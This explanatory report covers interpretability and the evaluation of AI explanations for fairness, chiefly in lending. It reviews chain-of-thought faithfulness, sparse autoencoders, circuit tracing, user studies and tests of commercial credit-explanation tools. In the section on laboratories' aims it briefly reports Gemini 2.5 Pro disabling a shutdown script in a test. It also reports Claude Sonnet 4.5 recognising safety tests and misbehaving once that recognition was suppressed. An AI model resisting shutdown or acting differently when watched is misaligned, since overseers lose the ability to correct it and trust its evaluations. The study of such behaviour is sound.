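Some researchers think the cue tests demand too much. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it does not mention the hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a related case with experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), treating the reasoning as a scratchpad. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it writes the next word. It can react to a simple hint within that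 limit, but for a longer calculation it has to write down intermediate results, where people can read them.

METR tested this with 131 clues of varying difficulty, attached to maths problems that the models had failed in ten attempts out of ten, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. The models often failed to mention the easy clues. But in 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model may have neither shown its steps nor said it was using a clue. A second model that read only the problem, the reasoning and the answer detected 99.3 per cent of clue use and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of honest solutions. METR had used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which might also have made them more open. The results held up when METR made modest attempts to prompt the models to hide their reasoning.

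Suppose the bank's model has to use figures from a dozen accounts to work out whether an applicant can afford a loan. It will probably have to write down the sums, and an auditor can check them. The model can react to a name without writing out any steps, so that case is more like METR's easy clues. The written reasoning can therefore be good evidence of how the model did a calculation, but if it doesn't mention race, that is only weak evidence that race played no part.

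*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* scored explanations by the share of an observer's wrong predictions about the model's other decisions that they corrected:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped 1.7 to 4.3 points more than those of an unrelated model that had given the same answer. This counts against the argument by Herrewijnen and colleagues that a model has no access to information about how it reached its answer, although the advantage is small.

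Even so, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations misled all five observer models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men.

In a task about predicting income, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in race and sex made little difference. This is compatible with the hidden biases in lending, because a small bias affects few decisions. If race changes 4 decisions in 100, an observer who ignores race can still predict the other 96. Explanations that help an observer predict decisions well on average could therefore leave out a bias that matters a great deal to those four applicants.

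### Sparse autoencoders

Other tools bypass the model's account and examine its activations. A single number in an activation rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to rebuild each activation from a few patterns, called features, chosen from a stock of thousands or even a million:

activation ≈ strength 1 × feature 1 + strength 2 × feature 2 + …

Training penalises rebuilding the activation inaccurately and using many features at once. Researchers, or another language model, then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give the feature a label, such as "mentions of living rooms". Researchers hoped this would turn any activation into a readable list of concepts. A bank could then see whether a feature for "female applicant" was active when the model refused someone, regardless of the reasoning the model gave.

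Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether the features were useful in practice for training probes. A probe is a small classifier, such as logistic regression, that learns to detect one concept from labelled examples. Using 113 datasets, the researchers trained some probes on the features and others directly on the raw activations. They expected the features to help most when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test texts differed from the training texts. The features brought no consistent improvement in any of these conditions. They did help to find faults in the datasets, but simple methods achieved similar results.

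Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a test much like the randomised models in the previous section. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which part of the mechanism was random:

| Test | Trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features were | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
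| Changing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A readable label is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a feature. The researchers also built artificial data in which they knew the true features. Three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, even though their reconstructions captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. A vendor could truthfully report that its tool reconstructs most of a model's activity even if the tool has missed most of the features.

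At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request not in the training data. Ordinary probes did better than sparse autoencoders and needed little compute. Karvonen and Marks likewise took simple averages to find the race and gender directions they used to reduce hiring bias.

### Maps from input to answer

A list of active features does not show which of them affected the decision. Circuit tracing tries to show this with an attribution graph, a map from the words of the prompt through the features to the answer. According to *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), earlier work of this kind aimed to give a complete account of the computation behind an output.

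The model itself is too tangled to map directly, so researchers replace some of its internal layers with transcoders. These resemble sparse autoencoders, but they learn to imitate what a layer does instead of rebuilding an activation. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes, the researchers also freeze certain other parts of the calculation at their values for the prompt in question. The effect of one feature on the next is then a simple product:

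effect = activity of the first feature × weight of the connection

Suppose a CV mentions Howard University and activates a feature for historically Black colleges with a strength of 2. If the connection from that feature to "interview" has a weight of 0.3, the feature adds 0.6 to the model's score for that answer. The researchers delete the weakest connections, and human experts work out a readable path through the rest.

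The resulting map describes one prompt, so a map for one applicant does not show how the model treats another. It also describes the replacement model, and *DifFRACT* (2026), which maps an image generator, warns that such a map can be internally consistent and still wrongly predict what the original model does. *DifFRACT* checks for this by switching off one feature at a time in the original and comparing the actual effects with the predicted ones. A vendor that shows the bank such a map should do the same. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) maps selected steps of a model's stated reasoning and looks for places where the maps and the stated reasoning disagree, but this comparison is unreliable if the maps are inaccurate.

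Changing the CV and rerunning the model is simpler and works on closed products, while autoencoders and maps need access to the model's internals. A map could still suggest which route a bias takes through the model.

### How the laboratories changed their aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in late 2025 that it had given up complete reverse-engineering of models as its main goal. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the decision in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team now chooses tasks with measurable results, tries the simplest methods first and develops complicated ones only if those fail. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuilt activations, without knowing how useful a given improvement was.

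The team used the new approach to investigate Gemini 2.5 Pro, which in a test sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its work. The researchers read the model's reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. To test this explanation, they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied.

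Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in Anthropic's existing safety tests, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction linked to this recognition from its activations, it misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

DeepMind later released more of the older tools in Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models. The team still considers autoencoders valuable for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team recommends collecting examples and using simpler methods. Some researchers objected that this practical focus could steer people away from fundamental discoveries, and the team concedes that more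 ambitious work might succeed with enough time.

An auditor worried about race or sex bias already knows what to look for, so it makes sense to start with the simpler methods. If a vendor says its tool can find biases that nobody suspected, the bank can repeat the planted-fault experiment from the previous section, adding a second group of staff who only change CVs and rerun the model. The tool is worth paying for if the group using it finds more of the planted faults.

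## Checking what people do with explanations

A loan officer who reads an explanation that matches the model may understand the model better, trust it more, notice that it treats a group unfairly, or make better decisions. One of these effects can occur without the others, so each needs its own test. Researchers test understanding by asking people which inputs drove a decision, and they measure trust with a questionnaire. They test whether people notice unfairness by asking who is at a disadvantage, and they test decisions by comparing them with the right answers. A vendor who reports that users trust its explanations has measured only trust, which is a benefit if the model is trustworthy but not otherwise.

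### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, reviewed 175 articles and found seven recurring claims about what explanations do for fairness. Support for them varies:

| Claim: explanations... | What the review found |
|---|---|
| make AI fair in general | Too broad to hold: a fully readable model can still be unfair |
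| let people report whether a model meets a fairness measure | They can show that a model uses a protected attribute, but this is a poor guide to gaps between groups |
| let people find the source of unfairness | Possible, but often only under strong assumptions about causes |
| let people reduce unfairness | Some methods reduce reliance on a protected attribute, but proxies can preserve the gap |
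| help people judge whether a system is fair | Some types help in some settings, and misleading ones do harm |
| make people feel that a system is fair | People tend to feel better informed, but results are mixed on whether they find the process or outcome fairer |
| let people apply their own idea of fairness to decisions | Little evidence, and people often follow the AI too much or too little |

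The claim about feelings has some direct experimental support, but it's the least useful to a bank that wants to know whether its model is fair. In one study that Deck and colleagues cite, people judged fairness mostly by whether the result favoured them, and they tended to call bad results unfair whatever the explanation. In another, explanations increased trust and perceived fairness even when the scenario suggested the model was unfair. A company that can choose between explanations has a reason to pick the one least likely to reveal unfair treatment, because it will draw fewer complaints.

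The review's database search dates from September 2022. Newer experiments have tested several of these effects directly.

### Extras that win support for a discriminatory model

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that ignores grades and predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and everyone else will pass. On records of about 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, it was right 93.7 per cent of the time, whereas predicting a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8 per cent of the time.

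The researchers recruited 83 people online and asked each to judge whether eight candidates would pass. One group saw the candidate's profile, a model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures. A third saw all this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates. The extra information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and sex.

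People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3 per cent of the time, compared with 75.3 per cent. Their average trust score was 25.3, while the group with the least information averaged 16.8.

The effect on perceived fairness was weaker. On a seven-point scale, the group with the least information rated the model's fairness on race 3.9, and the other two groups rated it 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the least information raised possible problems with race or gender, a higher share than in the other groups. Nobody fully worked out the model's rule.

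This was a small experiment with an extreme model, and it can't show whether the charts or the profiles of similar candidates persuaded people. The profiles gave the candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid the fact that the model predicted every Black man would fail. This trick is easy to check for. If a vendor's explanation includes similar applicants, the bank should ask what the model decided about each of them. It should also ask how accurate the simplest possible rule would be.

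### Better understanding, lower trust

The extras in that experiment listed many facts about each candidate but did not show which ones the model used. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested explanations designed to show how each input affected the decision. Their 818 participants, mostly non-experts, looked at seven loan decisions. In the main surveys, the decisions came from a model with five inputs, including sex, that had approved 24 per cent of men and 1.4 per cent of women in a test. Different groups saw different explanation formats, including those of LIME and SHAP.

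The format of the explanation made a large difference to understanding. Average scores ranged from 41.2 with LIME's bar charts to 23.0 with Anchors, which explains decisions through if-then rules. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28), apparently because they noticed its bias. Each extra point of understanding was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Together, these amount to about 0.63 fewer points of trust for each point of understanding. Once the researchers accounted for perceived bias, understanding had no significant link with trust.

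Three controlled experiments then tested cause and effect. The table gives the changes in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium:

| What the researchers changed | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated each input's effect explicitly | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replaced the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Kept the biased model but used a more complex display | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

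The first two results are what a buyer would hope for, since clearer explanations exposed the bias and people trusted a fairer model more. The third is a warning, because a design change made people trust the same biased model more while their understanding barely changed. If a vendor reports that a new dashboard increased trust, the bank can't tell whether that is good news without measuring the model's fairness separately.

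Self-interest mattered more than any of these changes. Participants' trust in the model was 1.26 standard deviations higher when they thought it would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them one. A bank that tests explanations only on approved customers will probably get overly favorable results.

The study made the bias unusually easy to notice because the explanations listed sex by name. Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because it listed sex and age, so they may have been reacting to those words as much as to how the model treated people. If a model used postal district as a proxy for race, participants would not see race listed in its explanations.

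### Spotting a bias without understanding it

A fairness dashboard avoids this problem by showing results for each group. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed one called FairAware with human resources (HR) staff and tested it on 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers. It showed results from a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers, for 10,000 invented candidates with biases built into the data. Users could examine four fairness measures, including the impact ratio, and a weighted overall score.

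The 70 participants were asked to pick a characteristic and name the group that fared worst. Of these, 42 were right, 14 were wrong and 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women". But few understood the measures well. The median score on a test of understanding was 39.6 per cent before participants used the dashboard and 43.2 per cent afterwards. Time spent on the task predicted who would find the bias, but neither test score did. Successful participants were also somewhat younger, and HR staff did no better than job seekers.

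People could succeed without understanding because the dashboard showed at a glance which groups scored worst. That is useful to a bank that wants someone to flag problems, but to choose a remedy, the reviewer has to know whether women receive fewer suggestions than average or whether the system treats similar women inconsistently.

How well people thought they understood the dashboard only weakly predicted their test scores, with a correlation of 0.26. It was more strongly correlated with their previous familiarity with fairness measures, at 0.51. Verheyden and colleagues therefore suggest building short quizzes into such tools. They also recommend giving people more time, but the study doesn't prove that longer sessions would help, since careful people may both take longer and do better. The study also had no comparison group without the dashboard, so a plain table of selection rates might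 have worked just as well.

### Whether people decide better

In an experiment published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues found that people can follow a faulty AI model even when shown evidence of the fault. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 457 clinicians diagnosed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, and about half of the clinicians received explanations with the AI's predictions. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (pslhub, 2023) reports that an ordinary model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent this drop.

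According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations had shown what was wrong by highlighting irrelevant information that the biased models were using, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The results may differ from those of the loan study partly because anyone can recognise the word "sex" in a list of inputs, while a highlighted area on an X-ray needs interpreting.

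Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people chose from a fixed set of answers. On average, people who received AI predictions with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people working alone, and 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received only the predictions.

If loan officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the AI and its explanations together would add about 8 points, but the explanations would account for little more than 1 of them. A vendor who compares officers using its full product with officers working alone credits the explanations with the benefit of the predictions.

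Even the small benefit is uncertain. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias (from flaws in how researchers ran or reported them) but only 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. The type of explanation (feature attribution, counterfactual or a set of similar examples) made no significant difference.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar result among specialists. When 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the model's predictions brought it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias.

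A trial with language models looks more encouraging at first. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and others received a diagnosis from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

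But GPT-4 itself got more cases right when it wrote out its reasoning (80 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in the plain format), so part of the radiologists' advantage may have come from better advice. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the explanations had no significant effect. That comparison left out the cases where the format could have mattered most, and another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's mistakes still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The trial therefore supports giving doctors this kind of output, but it is weaker evidence that reading the reasoning improved their judgment.

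### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Over-reliance means following an AI when it is wrong. Average accuracy can rise even as over-reliance gets worse, because following the AI more often leads to more correct decisions if the AI is usually right. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 80 of 100 yes-or-no loan decisions. Loan officers follow it in 56 of those 80 cases and in 10 of the 20 where it is wrong. They get 66 cases right, 56 by following good advice and 10 by rejecting bad advice. If a persuasive explanation then leads them to follow 64 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, they get 72 cases right but catch only 8 of the model's mistakes instead of 10. If those mistakes fall mainly on one group of applicants, that group may be worse off even though average accuracy has improved.

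In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations did not improve people's decisions on average. They made people rely on the AI more, and reliance on wrong predictions grew at least as much as reliance on right ones. People also took longer to decide, so a bank can't assume that an officer who spends more time on a case is checking it more carefully.

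Explanations don't always have this effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 per cent, with no measurable drop in how often people overruled wrong advice. The benefit was modest, at 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, and the range of uncertainty included no effect.

An explanation is most likely to help when checking it is easier than redoing the whole task. A loan officer can check almost nothing in "Existing debts: −14", but if the explanation is "Monthly debt payments of £1,900 on an income of £3,000, from the March bank statement", she can check the figures against the statement. She might find that the model counted a debt the applicant has since paid off.

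The radiology trial offers some indirect support for this idea. Radiologists who received a ranked list of five possible diagnoses followed GPT-4's top suggestion in 63 to 80 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. Those who received step-by-step reasoning followed it in about 30 per cent of such cases, but those who received a plain diagnosis did so in 25 to 31 per cent. The reasoning therefore avoided the harm done by the list, but it did not clearly help people catch more errors than a plain diagnosis did.

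Studies of other tasks point in a similar direction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may be more inclined to look at evidence. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. People were also more likely to question a decision when its visual and written explanations conflicted, but when both were wrong, they could doubly mislead people.

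*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the best form of support depends on the task, so the bank should run a trial with its own officers. It could use old loan files with known outcomes, including enough where the model was wrong, and randomly assign officers to see either the score alone or the score with the explanation. The bank should measure separately how often each group of officers accepts good advice and how often it rejects bad advice. It could also include a version of the model with a planted bias, as the JAMA experiment did, and compare the mistakes for each group of applicants.

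### Whether a gap comes from the system or from society

Suppose an officer does notice that the loan model refuses women more often than men. The model's predictions about women may be wrong, or they may be correct predictions of outcomes that reflect inequality outside the bank. *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025) uses the mathematician Paola Lopez's distinction between socio-technical bias, where inequality has distorted the data so that they misrepresent people, and societal bias, where the data accurately describe an unequal society.

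Fahimi and colleagues illustrate this with two fictional rejections. A company turns down a job applicant partly because she went to an all-female college. Its system learned from CVs that came mostly from men, so the company can rebalance the data, and the applicant can use the explanation to support a discrimination claim. A bank turns down a loan applicant partly because she has no property loan. Having one may really help predict repayment, but women own less property, partly because of past discrimination. They argue that the loan case calls for changes in society, which no adjustment to the model can bring about.

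SHAP would present both inputs the same way. Most readers would connect an all-female college with sex, but they would need outside knowledge to connect a property loan with it. The researchers also admit that the line between the two kinds of bias is hard to draw. Someone could argue that the hiring system accurately reflected a labour market that favours men, which would make its bias societal too.

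The bank can narrow the question by comparing men and women who received the same score. If 90 per cent of the women who scored 60 repaid their loans, but only 80 per cent of the men did, the model underrates women and the bank can correct it. If both groups repaid at the same rate, the scores match the records, but the records may still be unfair, for example if women defaulted more often because the bank charged them higher interest. The comparison also leaves out everyone the bank refused.

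Even when a prediction is accurate, an organisation still has to decide how to use it. Austria's public employment service designed a model to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work. The model gave lower estimates to women, people with care responsibilities and people without European citizenship. The design provided support to people with medium chances but not to those with a chance below 25 per cent. If women's chances really were lower, retraining the model would not have helped them, but the service could have used the same predictions to offer them more support.

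A bank can also leave out the property loan and measure how much accuracy the model loses, or decide not to use the model. So if a vendor says that a gap comes from society, the bank should still ask whether there is a less discriminatory alternative.

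## Checking the reasons given to refused applicants: evidence from lending

Refused applicants, like loan officers, read the bank's explanations. They cannot run the model or look at its inputs, so the refusal letter is often their only information about the decision. American and European law both give them some right to reasons, and researchers have tested whether commercial tools can supply those reasons.

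### What a lender has to tell the applicant

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending. Its detailed rules, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), these must be the principal reasons for that particular refusal and must match the factors the lender actually considered. The lender doesn't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be enough. The rules suggest that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. Legislators wanted people to be able to correct errors and improve their credit, and they expected lenders who had to explain themselves to discriminate less.

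In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces Regulation B, told lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving accurate reasons. It also warned that explanations based on an approximation of the model, as LIME's are, might not be accurate enough. On May 12, 2025, the agency withdrew this guidance and a 2023 circular on refusal reasons (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). According to NCLC (2025), a consumer law group, the agency presented the mass withdrawal as a pause while it reviewed each document, and it did not reject what the documents said.

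Lenders must still give refused applicants reasons. The CFPB changed Regulation B in April 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) concerns this requirement.

EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit as too low. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how much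 different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision. High-risk uses include assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). An amending law, in force since July 27, 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026), postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. For stand-alone systems, the start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 (Leaseurope, *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). Article 86 is separate from those requirements and its start date may not have moved, so a lender should check the date in the law.

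### An independent test of commercial tools

Buyers can rarely find an independent test of the tools vendors sell for this purpose. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) report the only public one they knew of. Stanford researchers and FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, ran the study together, with money from JPMorgan Chase, a Mastercard charity and Flourish Ventures. They published it in April 2022 and updated it in July 2023.

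Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Not all did every task. The researchers added their own versions of three free methods: SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles an input's values among applicants and measures how much accuracy the model loses.

Every company worked on the same credit models. The researchers had trained them to predict serious payment problems within two years, using the credit records of Americans who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. Two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 inputs. Two complex models, a larger neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, used all 652. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, XGBoost would rate the defaulter as riskier 87 per cent of the time, and the logistic regression 82 per cent. Four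 companies also built their own models.

The study doesn't identify which company produced which result, and the companies' code names change between chapters. A bank therefore can't use the results to pick a product, but it can copy the tests.

### Whether the tools found the real reasons

Each tool had to identify the four inputs that did most to cause each of 3,000 refusals. An application counted as refused if its predicted default risk was above 10 per cent. Nobody knew the right answers, so the researchers used two indirect tests.

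The first test looks for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four inputs. If the model would approve that applicant, something other than those inputs must have mattered. The second test changes the four inputs in the refused applicant's favour, within the range found in the data, and checks whether the model would approve her. A good tool should produce few approvals in the first test and many in the second.

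| How the tool chose the four inputs | Lookalikes approved, complex models | Approved after changes, complex models | Lookalikes approved, logistic regression | Approved after changes, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, inputs that raised the risk most | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, LIME was only slightly better than random choice. It did much better on the logistic regression, probably because LIME fits a linear formula. Random choice is an easy standard to beat, so the researchers also tried changing the inputs most closely correlated with those each tool had named. On the complex models, changing the inputs named by the SHAP versions in the table always lowered the predicted risk by more than changing these substitutes did. For LIME, this was true only 56 per cent of the time.

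Using SHAP did not guarantee a good result. One company and one of the researchers' own versions ranked inputs by the size of their SHAP credit and ignored whether it was positive or negative. Suppose late payments add 8 points to an applicant's predicted risk, card debt adds 5, and a long credit history takes off 12. Ranked by size alone, the long history comes first, so the letter would give it as the main reason for refusing her, even though it lowered her predicted risk. On the complex models, the study's averages imply that about 19 per cent of lookalikes were approved under this ranking, nearly five times the figure for SHAP in the table. A buyer who asks only whether a product "uses SHAP" would not learn which ranking it uses.

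The tests cover only the first half of writing a refusal letter. The lender then has to translate inputs such as "change in retail card balance over 24 months" into a standard reason that people can understand. The researchers could not test this step because the credit bureau had required them to hide many of the input names. The translation is harder with a complex model, because the lender has to reduce hundreds of small influences to four reasons.

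### Whether two tools give the same reasons

An applicant refused by one model might still receive different reasons depending on which tool the lender had bought. Two tools that used the better form of SHAP shared an average of 2.4 of their four inputs on the logistic regression and 1.8 on the complex models. Pairs of LIME tools shared 1.1 and 0.3, respectively.

Some of these differences are trivial. One tool may cite payments 30 days late and another may cite payments 60 days late, but both would appear in the letter as late payments. Blattner and colleagues therefore sorted the inputs into 14 broader categories and counted again. The average overlap rose only from 1.8 to 2.3 out of four, so the letters would still often differ, although they write that most of the disagreement between good tools on complex models disappears once related inputs count as the same. The inputs that the tools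 named had an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.17 for inputs picked at random.

Neither tool has to be wrong, so a lender can choose between several defensible sets of reasons.

### Why removing the blamed inputs did not help

The study then compared white applicants with Black and Hispanic applicants, estimating race from names and addresses. With cut-offs that kept predicted defaults among approved applicants at 5 per cent, the impact ratio was 0.66 for the logistic regression, 0.73 for XGBoost and 0.81 for the larger neural network. These models were unrefined, and a lender would normally try to reduce such gaps before using one.

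Six of the companies began by naming the ten inputs that contributed most to the gap. The best tools looked for inputs that the model relied on heavily and that were strongly linked to race. These tools often agreed on at least five of the ten. Tools that used only the link to race, or that left out one input at a time, did poorly.

Five companies went on to propose less discriminatory alternatives, and the researchers added a method of their own. The proposals took different approaches:

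- Two companies dropped inputs that they blamed for the gap and retrained the model.
- One reweighted the training data.
- The researchers added a fairness penalty to the training objective and varied its strength, which produced a range of models with different balances of accuracy and fairness.
- Another automated method combined such a penalty with adversarial training.
- A third tried many combinations of inputs and settings without using race at all, leaving a separate team to compare the fairness of the results.

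Dropping inputs brought "little to no improvement in fairness and substantial declines in predictiveness", according to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting*. The automated methods reduced the gap more and lost less accuracy. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, an earlier paper on this part of the project, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) found that the best automated method depended on the model and the measure of fairness.

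The automated methods also worked on a second set of records, which had more applicants from areas with many Black and Hispanic households. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 28 per cent of this set, compared with 20 per cent of the first, and their default rate was 34 per cent, compared with 22. This is encouraging, given that the fairness of the chest X-ray models often failed to carry over to other hospitals. But the second set also consisted of past credit card applications, so it was a milder test than a new lender or live use would be.

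The companies could find the inputs behind a gap but failed to close it by removing them, mainly because other inputs carry much the same information. Suppose a model's average predicted risk is 12 points higher for Black applicants than for white applicants, and 6 of those points come through payments that were 30 days late. The bank drops that input and retrains. The new model relies more on payments that were 60 days late, which many of the same people also have. This restores 5 of the 6 points, so the gap falls only from 12 points to 11. The model also becomes less accurate, because it can no longer identify people who paid 30 days late but never 60.

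The two tests of the ten blamed inputs fit this account. In one, the researchers changed the mix of applicants until a blamed input had the same distribution in both groups. Related inputs shifted with it, and the gap shrank considerably. In the other, they changed only the blamed inputs, and the gap shrank less. An explanation can correctly identify late payments as a source of the gap, but deleting one column still leaves information about late payments in related columns.

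An automated search avoids the problem because it adjusts all the inputs together while measuring the gap between groups. It can reduce a useful input's weight without dropping it, or give more weight to others that predict default about as well but differ less between groups.

The result does not rule out the traditional approach, because the study tested only a few specific recommendations and the hidden input names made it hard for the companies to use their knowledge of lending. One company considered only inputs whose names it could see. A lender that knows what its inputs mean might also transform one instead of dropping it, for example by replacing income with the ratio of debt to income.

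### Whether lenders still have to look for alternatives

For decades, American lenders had a legal reason to search for less discriminatory alternatives, because Regulation B recognised liability for disparate impact under the name "effects test". The test dated from 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026). The CFPB removed it in an April 2026 rule that took effect on July 21, 2026.

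Two fair-lending groups and two companies sued in May to overturn the rule. One of the companies, SolasAI, took part in the study. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) describes services to detect and reduce bias in credit models. Lenders have less reason to buy such services if the law no longer penalises unequal effects. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the judge has scheduled written arguments until January 12, 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal.

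The rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, or state laws on unequal effects, as KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) points out. A mortgage lender therefore still has a legal reason to search, while a credit card lender's legal reason may depend more on the states where it does business.

The search can raise a legal question because a fairness penalty uses applicants' race during training, although the finished model never receives it. The companies in the study disagreed about whether the law allows this, and FinRegLab lists it as a question regulators could give guidance on. A cautious bank could use the automated search that leaves race out and have a separate team measure the gaps afterwards.

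### Whether the applicant can act on the advice

A list of reasons tells an applicant what counted against her, while counterfactual advice tells her what to change. Suppose a model starts with a default risk of 3 per cent, then adds 1 percentage point for every £1,000 of card debt, 1 for every £1,000 of other loans and 2 for every credit application in the past six months. The bank refuses anyone above 10 per cent. An applicant with £5,000 of card debt, no other loans and three recent credit applications has a risk of 14 per cent. The bank could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with £4,000 less card debt, or that she would have got it with only one recent application.

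Suppose she takes out a £4,000 personal loan to pay down the card. Her card debt falls as the bank advised, but her other debt rises by the same amount, and applying for the loan counts as a fourth credit application. Her predicted risk is now 16 per cent. The advice described the model correctly, but it assumed that nothing else would change. Blattner and colleagues give a similar warning about card balances. Predicting the effect of advice requires knowing how one change causes others, which a model cannot learn from its data alone.

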